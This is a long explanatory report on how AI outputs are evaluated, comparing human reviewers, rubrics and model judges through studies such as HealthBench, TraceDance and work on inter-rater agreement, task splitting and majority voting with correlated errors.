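Argonaut relied on training and review instead of voting. New workers studied a guide for several days and had to pass a quiz. For their first four weeks, reviewers checked everything they did. Reviewers corrected mistakes, left comments and could send the work back. The system promoted fast, accurate workers to reviewer, and the best reviewers checked other reviewers' work.

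The company could not afford to recheck every task, so a model called TaskGrader predicted how much of each one a reviewer would change. Its inputs included how long the task took, what the worker had altered and how well the worker had done before. Tasks with the highest predicted error went to a reviewer, and the model then helped decide which of those needed a second review. The team trained TaskGrader only on tasks chosen at random for review, because the tasks the model had selected contained more errors than usual.

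With one review for every five tasks, this system caught 118% more errors than random checks. The improvement was 54% with two reviews for every five tasks and 16% with as many reviews as tasks. Two of the researchers also compared the original and reviewed versions of 71 tasks that reviewers had changed by more than 5%, without knowing which was which. Review had improved 51 of them, made 7 worse and made no clear difference to 13. Second reviews mostly found errors in tasks that the first review had changed little.

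Facts about the task predicted errors better than facts about the worker. This is unusual, since projects built on small tasks often try to identify reliable workers and give their votes more weight. Haas and colleagues suggest that their incentives may already have driven away careless workers. More than half of the workers had stayed for at least two and a half years.

The team trained and tested TaskGrader on about 60,000 real tasks, but it counted a line as an error if a reviewer changed it. That count can include harmless edits and leave out mistakes the reviewer missed. The team did not test a split version of the same job, so the saving is only an estimate. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer is also less independent than someone who answers from scratch. Menu prices are either right or wrong, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether to buy electric buses.

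### Hidden reasons and surface polish

People who favour splitting reply that a judgement of a whole output doesn't show the reviewer's reasons, and that some of those reasons are bad. A reviewer may prefer the longer or better formatted bus report without checking its figures, and the developer could not tell. The lawyers' results are consistent with this, since length accounted for much of their apparent skill.

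Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, looked for the same problem in medicine. On their platform, clinicians chose between two models' answers to a medical question and also rated each answer on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The team analysed 5,168 choices that had both kinds of judgement. The clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness in 46% of these choices, and no higher for accuracy in 39%. In about 20%, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria the clinician had rated.

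The team also tested how well different ratings predicted the choices, on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. Winning answers also tended to be longer.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures don't show that clinicians ignored safety. Most of the 46% were ties, as expected when both answers are safe. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated as more harmful only 4% of the time, and a less accurate one only 2% of the time. Completeness is also more than polish, because leaving out a warning sign makes an answer medically worse. The stronger objection is that the vote alone doesn't show which choices were about safety. The model that clinicians liked best failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7%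 for their second favourite. The models didn't all face the same questions, so this doesn't prove the second was safer, but a ranking by preference would hide the difference.

Evidence that formatting sways people is weaker. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with headings, bullets and bold text 57% of the time, which could easily be chance. Most of the model judges in the same test favoured it much more strongly. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, raises the possibility that some voters do not read both answers, or that they go by length, tone or formatting. Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that most big disagreements between human and AI judges of school essays happened because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. Both authors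 work for No More Marking, which sells the AI judging. But Benton and Gallacher found that examiners who compared essays were no more likely to favour long ones than examiners who marked them, so experienced judges may resist some of these biases.

A model trained on people's choices can also have stronger biases than the people themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference model chose a vague one that listed broad topics.

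Rubrics don't fully solve this problem, because a reviewer's overall impression can affect their marks on each criterion. Someone who enjoys reading the bus report may give it higher marks for accuracy. Sending single claims to people who never see the rest of the report would prevent this, but they would lack the context.

Elhassan and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgement. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for accuracy or harmlessness, the researchers reversed the vote and recalculated the Bradley-Terry scores. Several of the more cautious models moved up the ranking. The method keeps a clinician's overall choice unless their narrower ratings contradict it, but it requires clinicians to make both kinds of judgement.

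## The case for letting models do most of the checking

Asking clinicians both to choose an answer and to rate it takes a lot of expensive time. It is cheaper for people to write or approve the criteria and for a model judge to apply them. The judge marks each output against one criterion at a time, and people recheck a sample of its verdicts. If they find too many mistakes, they rewrite the criteria, change the judge's instructions or replace the judge.

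For the bus report, a transport planner could write 20 criteria once, and a model could mark every later report against them. The model can also reread the whole report for each criterion, because each reading takes little compute.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries.

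Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score for a response is:

score = total points of the criteria it meets / total points of all the positive criteria

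Suppose someone with a cold asks about leftover antibiotics. The criteria might give 7 points for explaining that antibiotics won't help, 5 for listing symptoms that need a doctor and 3 for asking how long the person has been ill. They might also take away 8 points for telling the person to use the leftover tablets. The maximum score is 15 points. A response that meets the first and third criteria scores 10/15, or 0.67. If it also suggests taking the tablets just in case, it scores 2/15, or 0.13. Negative points let physicians penalize one dangerous sentence heavily, whereas that sentence would hardly change a score based on the share of claims that are correct.

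GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether the response meets each criterion, with a separate request for each one. Agnoli and colleagues used the same procedure on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. They marked 3,474 overviews against 41,180 criteria, although nobody marking on their team had clinical expertise. The overviews scored 38.2% of the available points. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of overviews contained it.

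These results depend on whether the grader marks as a physician would. To test this, OpenAI collected 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether a response met a criterion. It compared the grader with them using macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" even if one is rare. For each of these two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × times both gave it / (times the physician gave it + times the grader gave it)

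Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose a physician decides that a response meets 80 of 100 criteria. The grader marks 75 of those 80 as met, but also 8 of the other 20. The grader and the physician agree 87% of the time, but F1 is 0.92 for "met" and only 0.65 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.78. Random guessing would score 0.5 at best.

Agnoli and colleagues found that, on a random 3,000 of these cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians. In a much smaller check of 52 conversations for a Japanese version of the benchmark, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, lower than the physicians' 0.728.

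The graders therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but that is a modest standard. The comparison also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. About 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used were written for a single conversation, and nobody had compared the grader with physicians on those.

A score can also change with the grader. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones, so no single adjustment would make their scores comparable. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 as a grader marked fewer criteria as met than a judge calibrated to physicians did, for all 11 models tested. Developers comparing models should use the same grader for all of them.

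OpenAI followed HealthBench with a harder benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Physicians wrote its conversations and criteria, and about a third of the examples came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) gives the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

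Rubrics may favour models here, since a long answer can meet more criteria than a doctor's brief one. But in June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians, across 3,500 responses, rated those from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by other physicians. This makes it less likely that the model judge alone explains the earlier result, though OpenAI ran both tests on its own models.

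### Models, researchers and crowd workers

Political scientists often ask small questions about texts, such as whether a speech is about taxes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies and 100 texts for each question. The three researchers, all PhD students, answered separately without discussing difficult cases. They gave 13 models the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

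On the seven questions where the researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models did about as well as another researcher would have, but even 0.61 is below the level that social scientists usually want for tentative conclusions.

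The team also recruited 165 crowd workers and disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from using chatbots. Each worker answered one question about 20 texts, half from those the models had agreed on most and half from those they had agreed on least. The workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did on both halves.

People and models tended to struggle with the same texts. On the more reliable questions, the models matched a researcher's answer about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions. For one question, about an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker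 models did worse with the longer instructions.

This is good evidence that a capable model can replace an ordinary crowd worker on short classification tasks. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the researchers had no training or practice on the individual tasks, and a trained team would probably have agreed more. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to help draft the codebooks, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow.

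### Why several judges can make the same mistake

If one model judge is unreliable, a developer can average several. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a panel on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as editing software. Their system takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it just before the agent did something undesirable, and gives the earlier part to another model. Three model judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score that model's next step from 0 to 5 against a rubric. The step passes if the average score is at least 4.

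Two people also marked each of 84 responses. The panel agreed with them on pass or fail 81.0% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between the panel and people and 0.31 between the two people. When the panel passed a response, a person agreed 44.7% of the time.

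All three judges marked more generously than people did, with averages of 2.02, 2.46 and 2.90 compared with 1.68. The panel agreed with people on pass or fail more often than any single judge did, so averaging removed some individual mistakes. But the panel's average mark was still 2.46, because all three judges were too generous.

Voting has the same weakness. Suppose three judges each get 20% of claims wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10.4% of the time. If instead half of each judge's mistakes are on claims that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 13.1% of the time. Adding more judges with the same shared mistakes could never bring this below 10%.

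Model judges can share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. They also usually receive the same rubric, so a badly written criterion can lead to errors in all their judgements. Using judges from three companies was not enough to remove the leniency in TraceDance. Human reviewers make shared mistakes too.

### Judges that prefer machine writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a more serious shared bias. They took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A model judge then compared the two versions, in both orders, and picked the model's version as better in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which of two models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6) wrote and which judged.

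Using criteria made the bias worse. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for each section, the model-written version scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to list specific claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper and penalised authors who had sensibly left things out. Similarly, a rubric that listed 20 facts about buses could favour a report that mentioned all 20 over one that focused on whether the buses could finish their routes in winter.

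Li and colleagues assumed that the published sections were better without asking human readers to confirm this. *LitReview Arena* (2026) has more direct evidence, because experts ranked human-written literature reviews above those from models. A model judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and a gap this large means the judge would almost never choose the human review. The judge did better on the narrower question of whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores had a 0.55 correlation with the experts'. It was less reliable on whether evidence supported the claims.

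Model judges can also be too lenient. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares their ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a difference that the expert ratings did not support.

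That judge is now an old model, but newer ones have similar problems. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The size of this bias varies between models. The TraceDance study by Min and colleagues compared each judge's marks with those of the other two. GPT-5.6-Sol favoured its own responses by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear preference.

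Li and colleagues tried to correct the bias by using expert writing to improve the rubrics. Their method has four steps:

1. Take passages by expert writers and have a model write competing versions.
2. Have a model generate rubrics, and have a judge mark both versions against them.
3. Show another model the cases where the machine's version scored too well, and have it revise the instructions for generating rubrics.
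4. Train the writing model against the new rubrics, then repeat the process until the rubrics can no longer find a gap between it and the experts.

Revising the rubrics needs no new human labels. On papers held out from the revisions, the experts' sections scored 4.2 points below the model's under the original rubrics and 2.8 points above under the revised ones. The revised rubrics rewarded writers for keeping to the purpose of the section and choosing what to leave out. The results still depended on the judge, since a weak one scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections higher even with the revised rubrics.

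Members of the team then compared the trained model with its untrained version, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. These 38 judgements came from the people who had designed the method, and none compared the model with an expert writer. The method also always treats the human version as better, so it could reward harmless habits that merely distinguish people from models. Li and colleagues told the optimiser to avoid "superficial tells", but their human test was too small to show whether it avoided them.

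### What people still do

Models can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to critique code and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

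Li and colleagues tried a newer division of work, in which a model designed test tasks for other models, model judges criticised the tasks and a person gave directions. The judges found real faults, including answers that the designer had left in supposedly neutral files. But when nobody gave directions, the tasks were far too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a person asked in one sentence for tasks about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83.1. With detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources, it scored 65.9. Each set had only ten tasks, so the scores are uncertain, but they suggest that people were still useful for deciding what to measure and how.

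People also have to write the criteria. OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics. Experts can then check whether a rubric leaves out anything they care about. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists criticised AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. Rubrics written before the scientists saw the follow-ups covered an average of 89% to 100% of their criticisms, depending on the question the scientists were answering.

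Finally, people have to audit the verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues used a second model to check whether the pages that an AI Overview cited supported its statements, and it approved 47.1% of them. Two people then checked 100 statements. The model had approved 51 of the 67 that they considered supported, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It had rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. These two rates can correct the overall figure:

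corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. The audit was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 69%.

To find difficult cases efficiently, Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a random sample and then look at texts on which models disagree. The random sample is essential because models that share a mistake will agree, so nobody would otherwise look at those cases.

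Some questions will stay ambiguous even after people have improved the instructions. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If reviewers find that 17 of the bus report's 20 claims are supported, one is false and two could reasonably be judged either way, the share of supported claims is between 0.85 and 0.95.

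## Whether people agree more on small questions

If careful reviewers can dispute two of the bus report's 20 claims, a developer needs to know whether splitting a task reduces such disputes or just moves them elsewhere. Supporters of splitting expect narrow questions to leave less room for different answers. Some researchers have tested this by comparing people's answers with a correct one, and others by comparing the answers with each other.

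### The same work, whole and in pieces

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, gave 110 online workers the same kind of work both whole and in small steps. Each worker did one of three tasks:

- In arithmetic, they added up ten prices on a receipt. In the split version they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.
- In sorting, they put seven lines of numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version they compared two lines at a time, and a program worked out the order.
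- In transcription, they typed out about 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the split version they heard five shorter clips, cut at natural pauses.

Each worker did their task four times, with and without interruptions for both the whole and the split version. An interruption was a simple arithmetic problem that covered the screen until the worker solved it. There were eight interruptions, about ten seconds apart.

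Workers made fewer mistakes in the split versions of all three tasks. In the team's statistical model, the share of wrong totals on receipts added up without interruption fell from about 10% to 5%. Splitting made arithmetic and sorting slower but did not significantly slow transcription. Workers given the whole recording stopped and started it about five times, so they were more or less splitting it themselves. When asked about difficulty, an average of 77% of workers preferred the split version.

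Interruptions had no clear effect on mistakes in either version. They slowed people down on whole receipts, while the split tasks took about as long either way. But across the three tasks, this difference between whole and split work was only a trend (p < 0.10), so it is the weakest of the findings.

Part of the gain may have come from a better method, since a worker who types in a running total doesn't have to remember it. Someone adding up the lifetime cost of a bus could get the same benefit by writing down subtotals. Each worker also did every step of their own task, so nobody had to interpret a fragment without having seen the whole. All three tasks also had a known right answer, which a recommendation about buses doesn't. When a task has a right answer, people agree more as they become more accurate, because they converge on that answer.

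### The baseline from preference comparisons

The obvious baseline for agreement on small questions is the preference comparison used in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Another group, whose rankings they did not use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people who guessed would agree half the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

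People also change their own judgements when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is the rate we would expect if each person had a settled preference but followed it only 80% of the time, with independent slips (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between reviewers could come from close calls that each reviewer might decide differently on another day. The team found slight preferences so inconsistent that it tested its models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

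Raw agreement on small questions is usually higher than 73%, but the comparison can mislead because some of that agreement happens by chance. The two reviewers who agreed on 90% of the claims in the better bus report had a kappa, which corrects for chance, of only 0.44, about the same as that of the InstructGPT contractors.

### Agreement on parts of an answer

The closest direct test is in medicine. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judged answers several paragraphs long to clinical questions, either whole or in smaller parts. Their agreement about correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 or 0.88 for the split versions. Splitting did not reliably improve agreement on the other two qualities they judged, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. On risks, agreement rose from 0.24 to either 0.43 or 0.27, depending on how the team combined the verdicts. Splitting may not reliably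 help here because an answer can give an adequate warning in one paragraph and none in the next, so an expert would need to read both to know the warning was there.

These figures use Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessers pick every option equally often, so it isn't lowered when one answer is rare. Two reviewers who each marked a random 5% of sentences as wrong would score 0.81 on a yes-or-no question, even though they agreed only by chance. If almost every sentence in the clinical answers was correct, that could explain some of the improvement.

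Evidence from student writing is less encouraging for splitting judgements into small questions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether models could replace human markers, but first measured how well the humans agreed. They used 631 short responses by German university students. Economics students discussed questions such as whether to use personalised nudges to save energy, and medical students suggested diagnoses and treatments. Between two and five trained raters marked each response, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions.

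Krippendorff's alpha reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on 5 of 31 measures in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. These counts include a total score for each of the eight tasks, and without the totals they are 3 of 27 and 29 of 68. All three in economics were the same question, whether the student had made a serious attempt.

A few of the results show how much the wording of the question matters:

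| Task | What raters decided | Alpha | Responses on which all raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | Whether the student listed one particular emergency measure | 0.97 | 98% |
| Ear infection | Whether the student named one particular complication | 0.91 | 96% |
| Ear infection | Whether the student gave any plausible sign of complications | 0.03 | 90% |
| Relocating a start-up | How coherent the response was, from 0 to 3 | 0.37 | 8% |
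| Energy nudges | Whether the student reached a clear conclusion | 0.04 | 29% |

Raters agreed almost perfectly when they only had to look for a named item. The low alpha for "any plausible sign" probably reflects how rarely one of the two answers came up, since the raters were unanimous on 90% of responses. That doesn't explain the last row, where raters agreed barely more than they would by chance on whether a student reached a conclusion, even though this is a small question with two possible answers. Narrow questions can still be vague, and Baumartz and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to one rater who seems to have had a different idea of what counts as a conclusion.

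### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

The total scores had alphas between 0.57 and 0.75, higher than most of the criteria. On the energy task, the six criteria behind the total had an average alpha of 0.31, while the total had an alpha of 0.65. The total was the average of the criteria, so this difference shows the effect of averaging noisy marks. Baumartz and colleagues take it as a sign that raters agree more on a holistic assessment, but no rater had assessed the responses holistically.

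People can agree reasonably well on a single overall mark too. In *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators' scores for the overall quality of essays had a weighted kappa of 0.755. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large differences more than small ones. Because the statistic and the essays are both different, this result doesn't settle whether an overall judgement beats an average of criteria.

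The effect of averaging is old and well understood. Suppose each mark is the sum of the report's real quality and a random error, and call the share of variation in marks that comes from real quality the reliability, r. If a reviewer marks k criteria and adds them up, quality contributes to every mark in the same direction. The variation it causes grows with k². Independent errors partly cancel, so the variation they cause grows only with k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, published separately in 1910:

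reliability of the total = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ten criteria each have a reliability of 0.4, their total has a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. Ten criteria that each look too unreliable to use could therefore produce a total that most social scientists would accept.

The formula requires the criteria to be parallel, meaning they measure the same quality equally well and their errors are independent. Rubrics usually break the first condition on purpose, because their criteria are meant to cover different things. If the ten criteria measured unrelated qualities, the total would be no more reliable than a single criterion, at 0.40. If those qualities had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the total's reliability would be about 0.65.

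When one reviewer marks all ten criteria, the second condition can also fail, because leniency or a good overall impression can raise every mark. These errors add up instead of cancelling. Even if all ten criteria measured the same quality, a correlation of 0.3 between a reviewer's errors on different criteria would reduce the total's reliability from 0.87 to about 0.64.

The formula's predictions can be far off, as the essay data show. In the task about breathing problems, 15 criteria had an average alpha of 0.63, from which the formula predicts 0.96 for the total. The actual figure was 0.72. Most of those criteria asked about separate diagnoses and treatments, and a student who thinks of one may not think of another. The prediction for the energy task was closer, at 0.73 against an actual 0.65. Both comparisons are rough, because alpha also treats consistent differences in strictness between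 raters as disagreement.

Averaging also makes some of the evidence for splitting harder to interpret. *LongEval* (2023) reports that annotators agreed more about whether long summaries were faithful to their sources when they judged each summary unit by unit. But the team averaged the yes-or-no verdicts on each summary and took lower variation in scores as a sign of agreement. Averages of many verdicts vary less than single ratings, even if people agree no more about any one unit.

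A steady total is enough if the developer only wants to decide which of two bus reports is better. But telling the model which claim to correct depends on the separate verdicts, which may be much less reliable.

### Agreeing on what to ask

All the raters in the essay study used one rubric. When people write their own rubrics, they can disagree before any marking begins. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. To check their automatic marking, they asked three people with experience of grading such cases to write checklists independently, all from the same case and instructor's solution.

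The checklists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two checklists for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. This measures only length, so two checklists of equal length could still have covered different things. Each grader then used their own checklist to mark the same model's answer. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and for one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

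The comparison covered only ten questions, so the exact figures could easily change. The graders were also more tolerant than their scores suggest. When they saw an automatically generated rubric beside their own, they nearly always judged the two either closely aligned or different but both valid. An open-ended question can have several reasonable lists of criteria. If a developer picks one, reviewers will agree more, but only because they no longer have to decide what matters.

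### Reliable answers to the wrong question

Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity, which people often confuse. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on how many times the bus report mentions batteries, but the count would barely help the council decide whether to buy the buses.

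One researcher they interviewed faced this trade-off when studying gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, so her team could not agree whether to label each sentence or each exchange. They chose the larger unit because it improved agreement. But if someone said three times in one exchange that a woman had wanted to have sex, the team recorded it only once, although hearing it repeatedly might well affect a jury more. The larger question therefore produced more reliable labels, at the expense of some validity.

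People can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had pairs of language students decide whether each sentence in a set of TED talks expressed an evaluation. The students agreed with each other relatively well on talks about entertainment. But when the team added a trained linguist's labels for a sample of sentences, agreement on those talks was among the lowest of the eleven subjects. The linguist is only one person and could be wrong, but the students' agreement wasn't enough to show that they were right.

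Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people making preference comparisons often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The labels therefore depend heavily on which annotators a developer keeps, but the remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, since consistent people may also hold different views from inconsistent ones.

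Developers who choose criteria by how much reviewers agree on them should be especially careful. In the essay study, the only economics criterion that passed the usual agreement threshold was whether the student had made a serious attempt, so this method would have discarded all the others.

### Which questions gain from splitting

Splitting helps most when reviewers disagree because they missed something. Someone checking 20 figures in one reading will overlook some, but someone checking one figure against a price list probably won't. Splitting can also help when two people respond to different parts of the same passage. In one of the TED talks, a speaker said biologists were furious with him because there was "absolutely no evidence" of life beyond Earth. One student labelled the anger and the other the emphasis. Imamovic and colleagues suggest dividing such sentences into clauses.

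Splitting a question raises agreement much less when people understand its words differently. Nakamura and colleagues more than doubled their agreement on one question by defining its terms, without making the question smaller. Splitting can also create disagreement if it removes context that reviewers need, such as a menu price that applies to a whole section.

On matters of taste, people may agree less on finer questions. Imamovic's students agreed less about what kind of evaluation a sentence expressed than about whether it expressed one. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), evaluators' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero, but there was more overlap in the ideas they each placed in their own top half. The overlap measure isn't corrected for chance, and two random halves of a list would score a third on it, so the difference is probably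 smaller than it looks.

Questions about something visible in the text are factual even when the subject is artistic. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), two coders read explanations of literary judgements and had a kappa of 0.71 on whether an explanation mentioned formal rules, such as syllable counts, or particular words and sounds. The coders found the more interpretive categories harder. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) similarly found weak agreement among people about whether a model kept a consistent style. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric did not consistently bring model judges into closer agreement with people.

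For the bus report, this favours checking the prices, the range and the size of the grant separately, and leaving one reviewer to judge whether the recommendation makes sense. Criteria such as "compares costs over the life of the bus" are harder to classify, because a reviewer can see whether the comparison is there but may have to use judgement to decide whether it is good enough.

A developer can find out why reviewers disagree by giving them some of the same questions again a few days later. If reviewers repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, they probably hold different views, and a narrower question won't help. If their answers change, the question may be unclear or they may be guessing. Harvey and colleagues recommend this check, and also letting reviewers say that they can't tell from what they have been given. They cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on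 language technology in which only 56 reported repeating questions this way.

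## What happens to errors when the parts are put back together

Suppose a reviewer checks each of the bus report's 20 claims separately and is right 90% of the time. The chance that this reviewer judges all 20 correctly is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Even a reviewer who is right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in 18% of such reports.

How much these mistakes matter depends on how the developer combines the judgements. If the developer only wants the share of claims that are true, a few mistakes do limited harm. When 18 of the 20 claims are true, the 90% reviewer will mark 16.4 as true on average, so the report scores 0.82 instead of 0.90. But if the developer approves a report only when every claim passes, the same reviewer will reject 88% of reports that contain no false claims. The strict rule does keep bad reports out. A report with one false claim passes only 1.4% of the time,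 because the reviewer must wrongly accept that claim and correctly accept the other 19.

### Adding votes

A majority vote on each claim can reduce these mistakes. Let p be the chance that each reviewer is right. Three reviewers reach the right majority if all three are right, which has a probability of p^3, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of p^2(1 − p) for each of the three possible pairs. Together these give:

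p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p) = 3p^2 − 2p^3

With a p of 0.9, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For any odd number of reviewers, n, the same reasoning adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

chance of a correct majority = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of n. Raising the result to the 20th power gives the chance of judging the whole report correctly.

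This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of each other, and that a mistake on one claim doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The first assumption often fails, for example when all the reviewers rely on the same out-of-date price list. If each claim has a 5% chance of all the reviewers making the same mistake, adding more reviewers can't raise the chance of getting all 20 claims right above 0.95^20, or about 36%.

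The last column of this table shows that case. Each reviewer is still right 90% of the time, but half of their mistakes are on claims that mislead everyone.

| Reviewers per claim | Judgements needed | All 20 right, independent mistakes | All 20 right, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 60 | 57% | 31% |
| 5 | 100 | 84% | 35% |
| 7 | 140 | 95% | 36% |

A majority vote can fail even when a claim misleads only some of the reviewers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong on every question where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a claim misleads 60% of reviewers, one reviewer has a 40% chance of judging it correctly, a majority vote of three has a 35% chance, and a majority vote of five has a 32% chance.

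The same paper gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of correlated ones is worth. If n is the number of voters and c is the average correlation between them, then:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to nine model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. They were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. A 5% rate of claims that mislead every judge is therefore realistic, at least when the judges are models.

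Voting can be less accurate than relying on one good judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but those that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

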